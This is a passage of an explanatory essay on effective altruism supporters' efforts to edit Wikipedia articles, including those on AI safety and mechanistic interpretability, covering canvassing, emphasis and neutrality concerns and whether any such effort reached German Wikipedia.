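The accusation of canvassing would have been plausible. A handful of people can look like a consensus on a quiet talk page, and an editor wrote in a separate Forum post that three or four allies would probably be enough to win a long argument they were having on a contentious subject. The same editor acknowledged that recruiting people elsewhere for a particular page breaks Wikipedia's rules.

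Accurate edits can also tilt an article, and they are harder to object to. One Forum commenter approved of supporters who had updated the biographies of prominent people, such as the economist Michael Kremer, to highlight founding roles in Giving What We Can (which asks people to pledge part of their income) or other ties to the movement, and said the additions were accurate. But if supporters add the movement to every biography where it fits, and nobody does the same for these people's other affiliations, readers will overestimate the movement's importance.

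Another commenter wanted the English articles on AI risk to cite recent safety research and reports on AI timelines from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes. Citing those reports would have made the articles rely more on the movement whose concerns they described, though the reports may well have been the most detailed work available.

The reply to these objections is that informed people are the ones who notice what is missing, and that others can check open, well-sourced edits. For example, one Forum reader rewrote the article on aptamers, the subject of a master's thesis, and it receives about 50,000 views a year. That is an easy case, though, because hardly anyone has a cause to promote in molecular biology.

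Keeping a movement's supporters away would not make the remaining editors neutral either, because opponents can also have a stake in its article. A commenter sympathetic to cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, complained that the English article dwelt on bankrupt companies from before 1973 and barely mentioned the trusts that cryonics organisations have used since. The commenter also alleged that an editor hostile to a blogger had supplied claims to a journalist in order to cite the resulting newspaper article on Wikipedia. These are one person's allegations.

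On balance, the reply is right about facts but weaker about emphasis. Anyone can check whether a footnote supports a sentence, but an editor has to know the critics to judge whether an article gives one of them too little space. Disclosure helps with emphasis only if such an editor is watching the page.

More recent appeals to edit Wikipedia have concerned AI safety. In *Mech interp wiki page and why you should edit Wikipedia*, Jo and Noah describe writing the first English Wikipedia article on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. They call filling such gaps "cheap field-building" and think that an article makes a field more credible to outsiders. That is an odd reason to write an encyclopedia article, because Wikipedia is supposed to cover subjects that independent sources have already shown to matter. A researcher in agent foundations, which seeks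 a mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, replied that too few people agreed on what "agent foundations" meant for anyone to write a fair article about it, so any page would be its author's opinion of what the field should become.

### Did any of this reach German Wikipedia?

Searches found no organised effort to edit German Wikipedia's articles on these subjects. The WikiProject's 22 participants described their interests in some detail, but none mentioned German. The unfinished German draft on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* seems to predate the Forum's appeal by about six years, and nothing connects it to a campaign.

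On the Forum, imp4rtial and Stafforini favoured working on English articles. They wrote that these usually get ten to a hundred times as many views as their counterparts in other languages, and that editors in those languages often translate them. Improving the English text should therefore help everyone eventually. This is optimistic about German, since a volunteer would have to add each later improvement to the German article by hand.

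Other Forum members favoured translation. One called it an easy win for languages with more than several million speakers, which would include German, but insisted that unpaid volunteers do it. Another had set up a project that paid about ten full-time translators and had published hundreds of articles. Wikipedia's volunteers resisted it at first, and the project responded by becoming more open and checking quality more thoroughly. In their comment, the founder didn't say whether German was among the languages.

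German-speaking supporters have also worked on translations outside Wikipedia. The Forum's *Effective Altruism in German* page lists a June 2024 post about a German translation and audio version of utilitarianism.net, an online textbook. Textbook authors have full control over the wording and don't need independent sources to justify a chapter. On German Wikipedia, the same supporters would have to defend their text to volunteers who have no obligation to the movement.
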